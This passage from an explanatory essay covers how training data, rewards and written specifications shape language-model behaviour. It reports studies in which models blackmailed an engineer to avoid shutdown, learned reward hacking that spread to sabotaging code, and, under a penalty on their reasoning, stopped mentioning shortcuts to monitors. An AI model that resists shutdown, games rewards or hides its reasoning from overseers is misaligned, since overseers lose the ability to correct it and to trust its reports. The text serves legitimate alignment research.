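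The disagreement resembles the earlier one about label noise. A student can correct its supervisor if it has an independent source of information, such as its own knowledge or a second supervisor with different faults. A model that learned about alpacas from the same mislabelled posts would have no such source. The hopeful view is therefore most plausible for tasks the model learned from better data elsewhere, and least plausible for mistakes that are common across the web.

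### What happens to behaviour the signal never mentions?

Two models can give identical answers on every training example and behave differently in other situations. Their loss is the same, so it can't determine which one a developer gets. That must depend on something else, such as the network's design or its earlier training. Captions were an example of this, since people tend to leave out the obvious, and image models could therefore do well in training without learning much about positions or negation.

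*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the training of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally encouraged this behavior, that it had spread from other parts of training, or that safety training hadn't covered such situations and the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the lack of coverage was mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, whereas the test had the model act on its own with tools.

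Two further results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had shaped only the Claude character. Misbehaviour also fell faster when the researchers added tools and more varied instructions to the existing training exercises, even though the exercises didn't require the tools.

Training can affect behaviour that the training data never mentions. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes research in which models acquired a liking for owls, or violent tendencies, from other models' training data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced such an effect without a second model.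 They trained models to predict lists of random numbers, estimated how each number would affect the model's stated favourite animal, and left some of the numbers out of the loss. This changed the animal the models named. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and don't know why the method works.

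Removing bad examples may not remove a behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini whose only training after pretraining was to imitate example answers. Two were confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda attribute this mostly to unexpected transfer from the model that wrote the original answers. The third trait was negative emotion, and they suspect that the prompts they used left this behaviour underspecified.

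Behaviour that the data don't cover therefore depends not only on what the model learned before, but also on side effects of the data that a person reading the examples would not notice.

### Does web text about AI affect how models behave?

If models fall back on pretraining, what people write online about AI could matter, including science fiction and warnings about dangerous systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI:

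- One used ordinary, unfiltered text.
- One used text from which a blocklist had removed discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters, about 9% of the pretraining data.
- One used ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems choose a harmful or deceptive action.
- One used ordinary text plus a similar amount in which AI systems choose the better action.

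The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or pursue some other aim of its own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 questions, but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
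|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the most direct evidence about real web text. It doesn't show which text was responsible, because the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories. The much larger drop to 9% came from documents written for the experiment, about 2,800 for each matching question. That drop shows that text about AI can strongly affect a model's choices, even in situations the documents didn't cover. Adding misaligned examples had no such wider effect. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect the lack of a firm preference.

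Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and answering safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on extra misaligned examples also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A model's starting point evidently matters, but text about bad behaviour doesn't always lead to a worse finished model.

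The timing of the documents mattered less. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after the later training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The models trained on well-behaved examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general ability tests. All the models were far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation.

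Kutasov and colleagues found similar effects in Claude models. After they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that behaves well, none written to be about blackmail, misbehaviour in their tests fell significantly. A larger collection that also included documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the original blackmail was mainly due to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Claude experiments don't establish this, because they show only that stories about AI behaving well help, which could be true whatever caused the blackmail. Testing the claim directly would require removing the stories about evil AI from pretraining, as Tice and colleagues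 did on a small scale.

### A test from the same source can't reveal the gap

If training and test labels contain the same systematic error, such as tagging alpacas "#llama", a model scores higher by learning the error than by answering correctly. The audit of NYT10 found such errors only because people made new labels.

In their language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap (PGR) when they used correct labels to decide when to stop training than when they used the supervisor's labels, which the student was also trained on. Checking the student against the supervisor's labels had not revealed that it was starting to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

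The same problem arises when developers train on situations much like their safety test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They describe such training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

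Claude Sonnet 4 was also trained on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical problem. This reduced misbehaviour in the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment. Because its training data looked so different from the test, its good score is stronger evidence that it would behave well elsewhere.

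Developers can use separate tests to check whether improvements extend beyond the benchmarks used to develop a training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents optimised scores on some benchmarks. The researchers then tested the best methods on another benchmark and in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and found that the improvements carried over. All these tests could still miss a fault that nobody has thought of, which is why Kutasov and colleagues don't treat a blackmail rate of zero as a guarantee of safety.

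### How do ratings and rewards differ from web labels?

Raters, unlike people who post photographs, know they are labelling data and work from instructions. Their ratings are therefore closer to clean labels, and we should expect a smaller gap from the start.

Some of the gap remains, because raters can judge only what they notice, and a comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice. The earlier result about hidden context applies to paid raters as well as voters. A model trained on ratings can also be unreliable in situations that the raters rarely saw. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to select good responses to their ethical scenarios, the resulting training data was less effective than data selected by a language model given a simple instruction. They think the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such situations.

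Another difference is that web labels matter most in pretraining. Both pretraining and later training appear to affect how a model behaves, so the common claim that pretraining determines what a model can do and later training determines what it does is only a rough guide. The experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that some of web text's influence on conduct survives later training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining combined with imitation of example answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families.

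The third difference makes rewards riskier than web labels. A caption stays the same whatever the model predicts, but in reinforcement learning the model's actions determine the reward, and training strengthens any action that scores well. A faulty software test, like the lenient ones in SWE-bench Pro, does little harm if a model only imitates programmers who never exploited it. But if the model is rewarded for passing the test and finds a way to exploit it even once, training can teach it to do so regularly.

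Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) and co-authors note many public examples in powerful reasoning models since late 2024. Reward hacking can also lead to other harmful behaviour. Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking and trained it on real coding exercises from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat on the exercises, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study, although the reward did not require sabotage. Standard safety training with chat prompts then produced good behaviour on tests that resembled chats, which is weak evidence of how the model would behave in other kinds of work.

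### When a penalty applies to what a model reports

Developers can read a model's written reasoning to look for reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

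- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but the model could avoid it by not writing about them. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would conclude that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

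The three figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%. Vocabulary fell far more than that, so the model may have kept mentioning many shortcuts but in fewer or less obvious words.

Training itself produced the omissions here, whereas caption writers leave things out for their own reasons before any training takes place. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that pressure on written reasoning could teach models to hide their intentions. Dragan and Popa cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

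### What do written specifications add?

Developers can also state their intentions in words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which replaced a shorter set of instructions from 2023, describes how the company wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave and why. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The new document mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants, but it keeps some fixed rules, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

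Giving reasons helps address behaviour that the training signal doesn't cover. A rule against blackmail covers only blackmail, but an explanation of why it is wrong to coerce people to stay in operation also applies to threats and sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations much like those in the test, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

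A written specification still has to reach the model through training. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude to produce training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). An earlier version became public because a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite it, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). The text wasn't in the instructions the model received at the start of a conversation, so the model had learned it in training.

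A model can recite a document without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training did affect behaviour. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they had learned some of the content as facts about a character. How developers turn the document into examples also matters a great deal. To make the advice conversations, Claude wrote a response and then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. The misbehaviour rate was 19% for a model trained on unrevised responses and about 1% for one trained on revised responses.

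A model also learns what the words in a specification mean from its other training data. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because so much of its training text was written by people. A model that learned a distorted idea of "honesty" or "harm" from that text could misread the specification in the same way. If the same model wrote the training examples and judged the answers, its misreading could affect both. People would have to check some answers against the specification themselves to find the error.

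A specification also does not make up for a faulty reward. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating. Developers would still have to fix those exercises, because a model that follows the specification would score lower on them than one that cheats.
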